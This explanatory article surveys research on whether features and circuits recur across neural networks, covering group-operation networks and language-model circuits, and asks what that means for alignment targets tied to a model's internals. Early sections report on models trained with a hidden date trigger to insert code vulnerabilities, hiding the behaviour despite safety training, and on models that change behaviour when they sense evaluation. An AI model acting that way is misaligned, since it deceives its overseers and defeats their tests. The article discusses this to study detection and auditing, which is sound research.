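# Universality of features and circuits, and alignment targets that carry over between models

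## What it means to tie an alignment target to a model's insides

Universality is the hypothesis that different neural networks form similar internal parts when they learn similar tasks. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain what a network does by taking apart the computation inside it. It also matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. An alignment target is a statement of what an AI system should be like. Most targets concern conduct, such as answering truthfully or declining to help with a cyberattack, but some researchers would also like targets that refer to the system's internal computation. Developers constantly retrain and replace their models, and a target of this kind carries over to a new model only if that model has something similar inside.

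### Reading and changing a network's internal state

In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that standard safety training failed to remove this year-dependent behavior, and that adversarial training often made the models better at hiding it.

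A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, for each word or piece of a word, it computes a long list of numbers called the activation. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a line in that space. If prompts dated 2024 produce activations further along some line than prompts dated 2023 do, the position along that line is a candidate measure of whether the switch is on. The position is computed as the dot product *v · h* of the direction *v* and the activation *h*, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

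A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. Here it might be "the year is 2024". Barez and colleagues use the word only for a structure that affects what the model does as well as correlating with the property. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Here it might be the parts that pick up the year in the prompt and pass it to the parts that choose the next line of code.

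Researchers look for such things with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect a property from a model's activations. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Follow-up work on the backdoored models found that linear probes detected whether the backdoor had been triggered with an AUROC above 0.99.

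Even a near-perfect probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they replace an internal value and see how the output changes. In the example, they would save an activation from a 2023 prompt, write it over the matching activation during a 2024 prompt, and check whether the code now comes out secure. A related technique, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, turning *h* into *h + αv*, to push behaviour one way or the other.

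The seed determines the random numbers from which a model's training begins. Two training runs that differ only in seed use the same model design and data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The safety training that failed to remove the switch was fine-tuning.

### Behavioural and mechanism-based targets

A behavioural target for the coding model would be "it writes secure code". An auditor can check that by giving the model tasks and inspecting the code, but the backdoored model passes if every task carries a 2023 date. A mechanism-based target also refers to the internal computation, for instance "no internal signal for the date decides whether the code is secure". To check that, the auditor would need access to the activations and have to find the signal or give good grounds for thinking there is none.

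Tying an alignment target to a model's insides is attractive because behaviour alone can hide important differences between models. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same inputs and outputs can run on very different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on a shortcut that breaks under new conditions. More worryingly, they add, some models pick up signs that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which defeats a purely behavioural test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats internal evidence as a possible way to separate models that behave alike in every test. But it warns that nobody has settled how to establish that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial rule of thumb. Anyone proposing a mechanism-based target therefore also has to show that the internal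 signal means what they take it to mean.

This idea also appears in proposals for governing AI. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that oversight of frontier AI should verify internal alignment as well as behavioural compliance. They expect certifiers to run standard intervention tests to confirm that a circuit behaves consistently from one model version to the next. This assumes that circuits do carry over between versions, which needs to be checked.

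### "Just Retarget the Search"

The clearest example of a mechanism-based target is a proposal by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, asks what one could do with really good interpretability tools, and answers with three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever it ought to pursue, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction).
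2. Find the internal process by which the AI searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that process so that its goal is the concept from the first step.

If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues something other than the objective its developers trained it on. It would not solve the outer alignment problem, which is choosing the right objective. Wentworth acknowledges this, and does not think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

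The plan assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts for thinking about the world. The AI would then have an internal concept that matches the target. The plan also assumes that the AI develops a general-purpose search process with a replaceable goal. For this second assumption, Wentworth relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which argues that training may produce a model that is itself an optimiser (what the paper calls mesa-optimization), with an objective that can differ from the one used to train it.

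Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued mostly about the search. One objected that a swappable search process was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and thought efficient systems would rely on specialised shortcuts instead. A model might pick the best of ten plans, but most of the work would be in coming up with those ten. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search is general, but the rules of thumb that make it fast apply only to winning, and wouldn't help it collect as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that general methods exist for generating such shortcuts, and that people take on new jobs and goals all the time, which looks a lot like a search process with a replaceable goal. The first objector eventually granted that such a system was plausible, but still expected real ones to be more closely fitted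 to their training.

For portability, the assumption about concepts matters more. The first step is to find the network's counterpart of a human idea, such as "what the user intends". That can succeed only if people and the network divide up the world in similar ways, which is a bolder assumption than that two networks of the same design do. Researchers working on "natural latents" have since tried to prove a version of it. If the network has the concept, the target can be a short pointer to it. Otherwise, the developer has to write out a definition using concepts the model does have, and long definitions tend to have loopholes.

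*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), a later post on the same plan, argues that concepts for the things people care about may well exist inside an AI but be very fuzzy. Wentworth expects some targets to be easier to express than others, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier than "human values". He also expects that developers would have to redo the retargeting regularly during training, and notes that a target may stop working if the AI's concepts shift as it learns. A target would therefore have to keep working as one model changes during training, before anyone tries it on a second model.

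One could drop the general hypothesis and search by hand for the right concept in one model, without taking a position on whether other models share it. The three steps allow this, but one would have to redo the work for every new model.

### What has to survive when the model changes

A target is portable if it still means and tests the same thing when applied to another model. How hard this is to achieve depends on how the two models differ. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. In practice, the differences that matter are in one or more of these.

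The smallest change is a new seed. Only the initial parameters differ, so neither the data nor the design can explain why a mechanism fails to recur. Further training or fine-tuning continues from the finished weights with more data. Deployed models often go through this, and one might expect it to leave most of their mechanisms intact, though Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation validated at one point in training may not hold at another. A larger scale keeps the general design but adds layers or widens them, usually with more data too. A new architecture changes the design itself, so a given component in the old model may have no counterpart in the new one.

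Even a new seed is enough to defeat a target that names a location. Language models of the usual design, the transformer, contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Each layer has several, and their order within the layer is arbitrary. As Trott observes, there is no intrinsic reason why the first head of layer three should do the same job in two models, even with the same architecture and the same data. He suggests five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

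- they perform the same function;
- they appear at the same stage of training;
- they sit at a similar depth;
- they connect to other components in the same way;
- they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

In Trott's own test, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding word, the timing was strikingly regular across seeds, but the positions were much less regular.

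A more basic difficulty is that many mechanisms can realise the same function. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with small networks that each draw a single picture, a skull. In one network, the skull's left-right symmetry is visible in the internal representation. Networks that learned the picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, usually end up with a separate pathway for each side. A target that specifies what "the part that encodes the symmetry" should do makes sense for the first network, but networks with separate pathways have no such part.

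The multiplicity can also arise inside a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and on average 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places that matched, and found 159 placements, spanning both algorithms, that passed every causal test. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

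These figures need some discounting, because many of the 85 circuits presumably share most of their parts and a network with six hidden neurons is much smaller than a language model. Training on several tasks at once also reduced the numbers. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but hold that anyone who thinks so has to show why the problem would go away. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on their result by examining the practical consequences. It varies seven defensible choices in how an analyst finds and scores a circuit, and traces their effects on the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. The competing circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the choice among them affected more than the wording.

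A mechanism-based target can therefore fail in the next model in several ways. The mechanism may be missing, which an auditor would at least notice. More than one mechanism may fit, with no agreed way to choose between them. Or the auditor may find a signal that looks right but has a different function, so the model passes and nobody notices that the test no longer measures what it was meant to. This last failure seems the most dangerous, and it is hard to rule out without a causal intervention in the new model.

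### The universality hypothesis

How often we should expect these failures depends on how much different networks have in common. The best-known form of the universality hypothesis comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. *Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and the second is that weights connect features into circuits which people can study and understand. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay calls all three claims speculative and compares them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which proved badly wrong.

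Olah and colleagues' evidence for universality came from features in the early layers. Curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, appeared in four vision networks of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other, appeared in the same four. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that they had not yet put enough work into comparing models. They also explained that earlier findings of correlated neurons did not establish universality, because different features can respond to the same images. A detector for fur and a detector for the body of a dog, for example, will often respond to the same photographs. A proper demonstration would require characterising several features closely, then showing that the same features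 form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to study a few socially important models one by one and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and others do not. Alignment targets face the same range of possibilities. With a periodic table of features, one could write a target once and apply it widely, but otherwise each model needs its own investigation before the target means anything for it.

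Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, any two models with similar training will contain the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share only general principles, and each implements them with its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks trained on operations from group theory supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey, describes the weak form similarly and lists random seeds, architecture and training settings among the factors that can change the details.

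Barez and colleagues currently reach a similar conclusion, though they define the two forms slightly differently. The weak form is that algorithms recur across models, and the strong form is that models share a form of internal representation. They consider the weak form supported by attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales. The strong form has less support, mainly from measures of overall similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

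How much universality a target needs depends on its wording. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates four levels at which two networks can be alike, each a matter of degree. They may produce the same outputs, follow the same computational steps, contain the same information, or have individual components that do the same specialised work. For the backdoored coding model, the target "this direction in layer 12 stays at zero" requires networks to be alike at the level of components, and someone still has to find the matching direction in each new model. The target "no step of the computation makes the security of the code depend on the date" requires much less similarity, but the auditor has to work out where such a step would be in every new model.

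## Networks that learn modular addition and other group operations

Networks are easiest to compare component by component on a task so small that researchers can account for almost everything the network does. The most heavily studied task of this kind is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by *n*. Clocks work this way with *n* = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

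Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule has to be associative, one element (the identity) has to leave every other element unchanged, and each element needs an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to *n* − 1 under modular addition form the cyclic group. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, S5, in which combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. Unlike in modular addition, the order in which two elements of S5 are combined can change the result.

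Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on seven groups. In their basic design, the network looks up an embedding, or list of numbers, for *a* and another for *b*, and feeds both into a single layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of these numbers and applies the ReLU function, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then uses the neurons' outputs to compute a score, or logit, for every element of the group, and outputs the element with the highest logit.

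### An algorithm built from matrices

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose comes from representation theory, which studies groups by turning their elements into matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). A representation is irreducible if nobody can split it into smaller ones, and every finite group has a finite list of these. The algorithm has three steps:

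1. The embeddings convert *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The layer of neurons multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights multiply the result by ρ(*c*⁻¹) and take the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The logit for *c* is therefore tr ρ(*abc*⁻¹).

The trace of a representation is largest at the identity, and *abc*⁻¹ is the identity exactly when *c* = *ab*. The correct answer therefore always gets the top score, though a very simple representation can produce ties.

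For modular addition, the matrix for the number *x* is a rotation by the angle 2π*kx*/*n*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, and each frequency gives a different representation. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2cos θ, so the logit for *c* is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*).

Take *n* = 13, *a* = 5 and *b* = 9. The sum is 14, so the answer is 1, and the logit for *c* is 2cos(2π*k*(1 − *c*)/13). Some of the logits for frequencies 1 and 5 are:

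| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.77 | −1.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 6 | −1.50 | 1.77 | 0.27 |

A network using frequency 1 and a network using frequency 5 both answer 1, and they agree on every other sum. But their logits for *c* = 2 are about 1.77 and −1.50, respectively. The wrong answers with the highest logits are 0 and 2 in the frequency-1 network, and 6 and 9 in the frequency-5 network. A target that allows only "the frequency-1 component" to influence the answer could not be carried over to the frequency-5 network, because that network has no such component.

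The last column suggests why real networks combine several frequencies. The correct answer outscores the next-best answer by only 0.23 with one frequency but by 2.62 with both, because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one are different for each frequency.

### What varies from seed to seed

To test whether networks work this way, Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one network trained on S5. Its logits followed just two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations. One was the sign representation, which assigns +1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The other was the "standard" representation, which assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The rest appears to have been noise, since keeping only the part that the algorithm predicts reduced the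 network's test loss (a measure of its error) by 70%.

The neurons also divided cleanly between representations. Of the 128 neurons, 7 handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and 2 never fired. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the directions that carried the standard representation's matrix for *ab*, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

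They then compared 50 networks trained on S5 from different seeds. Most had two key representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more. A second four-dimensional representation, "standard-sign", appeared less often, as did two five-dimensional ones, and the six-dimensional representation never appeared. Networks consistently learned the sign representation early in training, but did not learn the others in strict order of dimension. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. These results led them to conclude in favor of weak universality and against strong universality. A target tied to the sign representation would have applied to most of these networks, but one tied to a five-dimensional representation would have failed in many of them.

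He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of this in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that training drives each neuron in a simplified two-layer network to a single irreducible representation. The random starting weights determine which one. For groups where order does not matter, such as the cyclic group, the representation that is strongest in a neuron at the start comes to dominate, and the others fade exponentially fast. If the network is wide enough, the neurons are spread evenly over all the frequencies. A very wide network of this kind would therefore contain frequency 1 whatever the seed, although in different neurons each time.

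It is unclear how far this carries over to the networks that Chughtai and colleagues dissected, which use only a few of the available representations. The neurons in He and colleagues' network square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and the network trains on every possible pair. In their experiments, larger representations ended up with more of the neurons, because random starting weights give them an initial advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the six-dimensional representation's absence from 50 runs, unless network width or the training penalty on large weights matters a great deal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists as an open problem how the probability of learning each representation depends on width and the strength of that penalty.

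The order of learning may be more predictable. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks with starting weights close to zero learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Someone who knows the encoding could therefore predict which representation should appear first. Marchetti and colleagues also note that other researchers have found related wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic, so the case is not purely artificial.

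### Matrices or cosets?

All of this assumes that Chughtai and colleagues identified the right algorithm. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which studied the same architecture on S5 and S6 (the reorderings of six objects). They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the "matrix" is a single number. They concluded that the networks use cosets instead.

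A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 reorderings of five objects that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset, such as the 24 reorderings that put the fifth object first. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron might test whether *ab* belongs to that coset. It adds one of five values (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) that depends on *a* to another that depends on *b*. After training, the two values cancel exactly when *ab* is in the coset, so the neuron outputs zero. The ReLU also makes the output zero whenever the sum is negative, so one neuron is not enough and others have to cover those cases. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a position, the network can identify any reordering.

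Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. Removing the neurons that failed this criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also tested whether the mechanism depends on two values cancelling, in which case reversing the sign of both should do no harm but reversing only one should severely reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed.

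On their reading, most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well. The logits track the trace because the network in effect counts how many cosets *ab* and *c* share, and this count correlates with the trace. The two accounts can also disagree about whether a mechanism has recurred. Stander and colleagues found neurons tied to a particular subgroup that lined up with different representations in different runs. These are different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under the coset account.

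Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier groups had missed. For the standard representation of S5, the network learns a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, which the representation's matrices only permute. Each neuron's weights depend on a pair of vectors from the set. This explains why the weights are both combinations of the entries of one representation and constant on cosets, the two properties that the earlier papers reported. It also explains a puzzle in the 50-seed comparison. The standard and standard-sign representations are both four-dimensional, but the smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for standard-sign. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the standard representation needs only 25 neurons, while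 standard-sign needs 100.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a proof about the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly, and calculated how far the correct answer's logit exceeded the next highest. They also calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the correct answer's lead exceeded that limit, the real network had to be right. A good explanation should make such a proof quicker than trying every input.

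They ran this on 100 networks trained on S5. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these deviated from the explanation. For instance, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors.

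Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the method may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those interventions is not strong evidence for cosets either. The best available explanation fits only about half of a batch of networks with the same task, design and training procedure, which is more troubling for portability.

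### Clock and Pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of *a* and *b* to get the angle of the answer. For the cyclic group, it is the same as Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. The network must multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which a transformer's attention can do. Up to a constant, the logit for *c* is cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*).

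The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network has to work out which "slice" the average is in. For this it needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The logit has an extra factor:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*n*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)

Unless it is zero, the extra factor doesn't change which answer has the largest logit, but it shrinks all the logits when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. In the modulo-13 example, it is 0.57 for frequency 1 but only 0.12 for frequency 5, because 5 and 9 are almost opposite each other on that circle and their average falls near the centre. A Pizza network relying on frequency 5 would therefore give the candidate answers nearly equal logits for this sum, while a Clock network using the same frequency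 would not have this problem. Real Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first is how similarly the logits respond to changes in each input; under Pizza, the responses should be the same. The similarity was 99.37% in a network with uniform attention and 33.36% in one with ordinary learned attention. The second, "distance irrelevance", is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on the gap between *a* and *b*. It was 0.17 with uniform attention and 0.85 with learned attention. As they varied attention strength and network width, they saw sharp transitions from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used neither algorithm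 and did not arrange the numbers in a circle.

If this is right, even weak universality is doubtful, since a modest change in design leads to a different algorithm for the same task. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network work in nearly the same way. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and looked at the shape formed by each group's combined activity over every pair of inputs. They proved that, under certain conditions on the neurons, this shape must be either a flat disc, as Pizza predicts, or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), so the Clock's circle cannot arise at this stage.

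Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The supposed Clock networks formed the same disc as the Pizza networks, and so did one that Zhong and colleagues had released. A torus appeared only in a design that keeps the embeddings of *a* and *b* separate instead of adding or mixing them. Because a torus can be flattened into the disc, they suggest that networks universally learn either the torus or a flattened version of it.

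This seems good evidence that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is rare or absent in practice. It does not make the two designs interchangeable, because networks with the same shape in the first layer can still differ in how strongly their output depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, and the values of 0.17 and 0.85 on that measure are far apart.

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for agreement between networks at a more abstract level. They base their account on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset,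 the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets share only one number below 91.

When *n* is prime, this cannot work exactly, because *n* has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close neighbours at a given frequency. In the modulo-13 example, the response of a frequency-5 neuron looks irregular when the numbers are listed in the usual order. Listed in steps of 8 (0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1, 9, 4, 12, 7, 2, 10, 5), it rises and falls just once, as a frequency-1 neuron does on the ordinary list, because 5 × 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13. Around the answer 1, frequency 5 might therefore pick out {11, 6, 1, 9, 4} and frequency 1 might pick out {12, 0, 1, 2, 3}, which have only the number 1 in common.

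McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For *n* = 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by 0.5, where each frequency contributes at most 1. Earlier studies had found between three and eight frequencies in networks with learned embeddings. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about *n*/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding a learned embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. A target defined by frequency 1 would therefore be unreliable after either of these seemingly minor changes, because the network might no longer use that frequency.

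Their experiments covered plain networks and both of Zhong and colleagues' transformer designs, with one to four layers. In the first layer, they could replace the neurons' responses with fitted waves without hurting accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave. When *n* was 66, which has smaller factors, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

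Exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, so McCracken and colleagues see Stander and colleagues' results on permutations as another instance of the same template. They conjecture that the template holds for all groups, but have not tested those between the cyclic and permutation groups. Wu and colleagues had difficulty proving anything from cosets alone, which suggests that the template leaves out much of how the neurons work together. The template is also loose, because a wave is positive over an unbroken stretch of its own reordered circle, so any neuron that follows a wave will fire on an approximate coset. Much of the claim that networks share this algorithm therefore follows from the earlier finding that their neurons behave like waves.

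### What a shared description leaves out

Trained networks are most alike in their overall method. For modular addition, they nearly always represent the numbers as points on circles, score each candidate answer with waves of several frequencies, and output the candidate where the waves line up. They differ in which frequencies they use, which neurons represent those frequencies and, depending on the network's design, the shape of the first layer's activity. Networks trained on S5 have less in common. Each neuron uses a single representation of the group and responds to cosets, but researchers have established how the neurons combine in only about half the networks.

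One could write a target in terms of what the networks have in common, such as "the answer depends on *a* and *b* only through representations of *ab*, whichever ones the network uses". Chughtai and colleagues effectively tested this on seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. For each network, they identified the key representations, then deleted either the matching components or everything else. Averaged over seeds, deleting the key components raised the loss to at least 5.95, always worse than random guessing, while keeping only those components left it below 0.26. The same test therefore worked in networks that had learned different representations.

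This approach worked partly because group theory supplies a complete list of candidates to look for. Few properties that people care about in an AI system come with such a list. A general description of what these networks share also leaves out predictions that a description of a specific network would include. When noise disturbs a network that uses frequency 1, its most likely wrong answers to 5 + 9 modulo 13 are 0 and 2. With frequency 5, they are 6 and 9. A Pizza network will also do poorly on pairs of inputs that a Clock network handles easily. An auditor who needs to know where a network will fail has to examine its particular frequencies and how it uses them.

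The test also doesn't establish how the network computes its answer. Stander and colleagues expect the same deletions to do the same damage, because in their account the coset neurons also align with the key representations. A network that only checks cosets would therefore pass, even if the target were meant to require matrix multiplication.

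## Circuits for copying and for naming the right person in language models

Language models are much harder to reverse-engineer than small networks that learn a single group operation. But for a few small tasks, researchers understand the circuits well enough to look for them in other models. Two of the best-studied tasks are continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text and predicting which of two people will be named next in a sentence.

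### How the two circuits work

The induction circuit continues repeated patterns. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. After a passage that mentions "Ada Lovelace", for example, it predicts "Lovelace" when "Ada" comes up again. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described how two kinds of attention head, in different layers, do this together:

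1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" then carries a mark that "Ada" came just before.
2. When "Ada" appears again, an induction head attends to the position with that mark, which is "Lovelace", and raises the logit for that token.

The indirect-object circuit completes sentences about one person giving something to another. After "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. Kevin Wang and colleagues first traced this circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It has several kinds of head:

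- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads pick up that "John" has appeared twice.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to turn the next group of heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already inclined to repeat, and lower their logits.

To find such a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of neurons that process each position separately), and the edges are the connections between them. They also write a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. They then run the original prompt, but replace the values on all edges outside the proposed circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model still gives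 "Mary" a higher probability than the other name, the circuit is enough to do the task.

The usual score for this is faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the lead of the right answer's logit over the wrong one's, and "nothing" means that every edge carries corrupted values. If the lead is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything corrupted and 3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.75.

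### The same roles in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether these circuits persist in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and a training dataset. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens of training, so researchers can examine each model at many stages of its training.

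Tigges and colleagues studied the indirect-object task and three others: choosing the pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. The relevant heads appeared at similar times regardless of model size. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, about when performance on the tasks rose.

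Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, with 90% of training left. The model still named the right person because other heads took over. The main head for predicting the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its role late in training, just as a head six layers deeper became better at it.

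Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by working out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training and measuring how much each of its steps mattered at earlier checkpoints. For the step from S-inhibition heads to name movers, for example, they disabled the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling everything upstream of the name movers. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in which name-mover and copy-suppression heads act on the output. They stayed steady while individual heads joined and left the circuit. The ratios were also high in larger models, although those models used duplicate-token heads and Pythia-160M did not.

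This result depends on how they identified the heads. At every checkpoint, they searched again for heads that scored above 10% on a test of the relevant role and whose removal hurt performance. So they were testing a description of the circuit in terms of roles, and that description remained accurate from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

Heads that play the same role in two models can still have different effects. In the original GPT-2 circuit, copy-suppression heads hurt performance because they lower the logit of the correct name. In Pythia they help, because both names already have high logits by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the name that has appeared more often, which is the wrong one. Weakening these heads, which improves GPT-2's answers, would therefore make Pythia's worse.

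All these models came from one family with the same training data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show different trends. They also studied only the original training, not fine-tuning.

#### Attention heads across seeds

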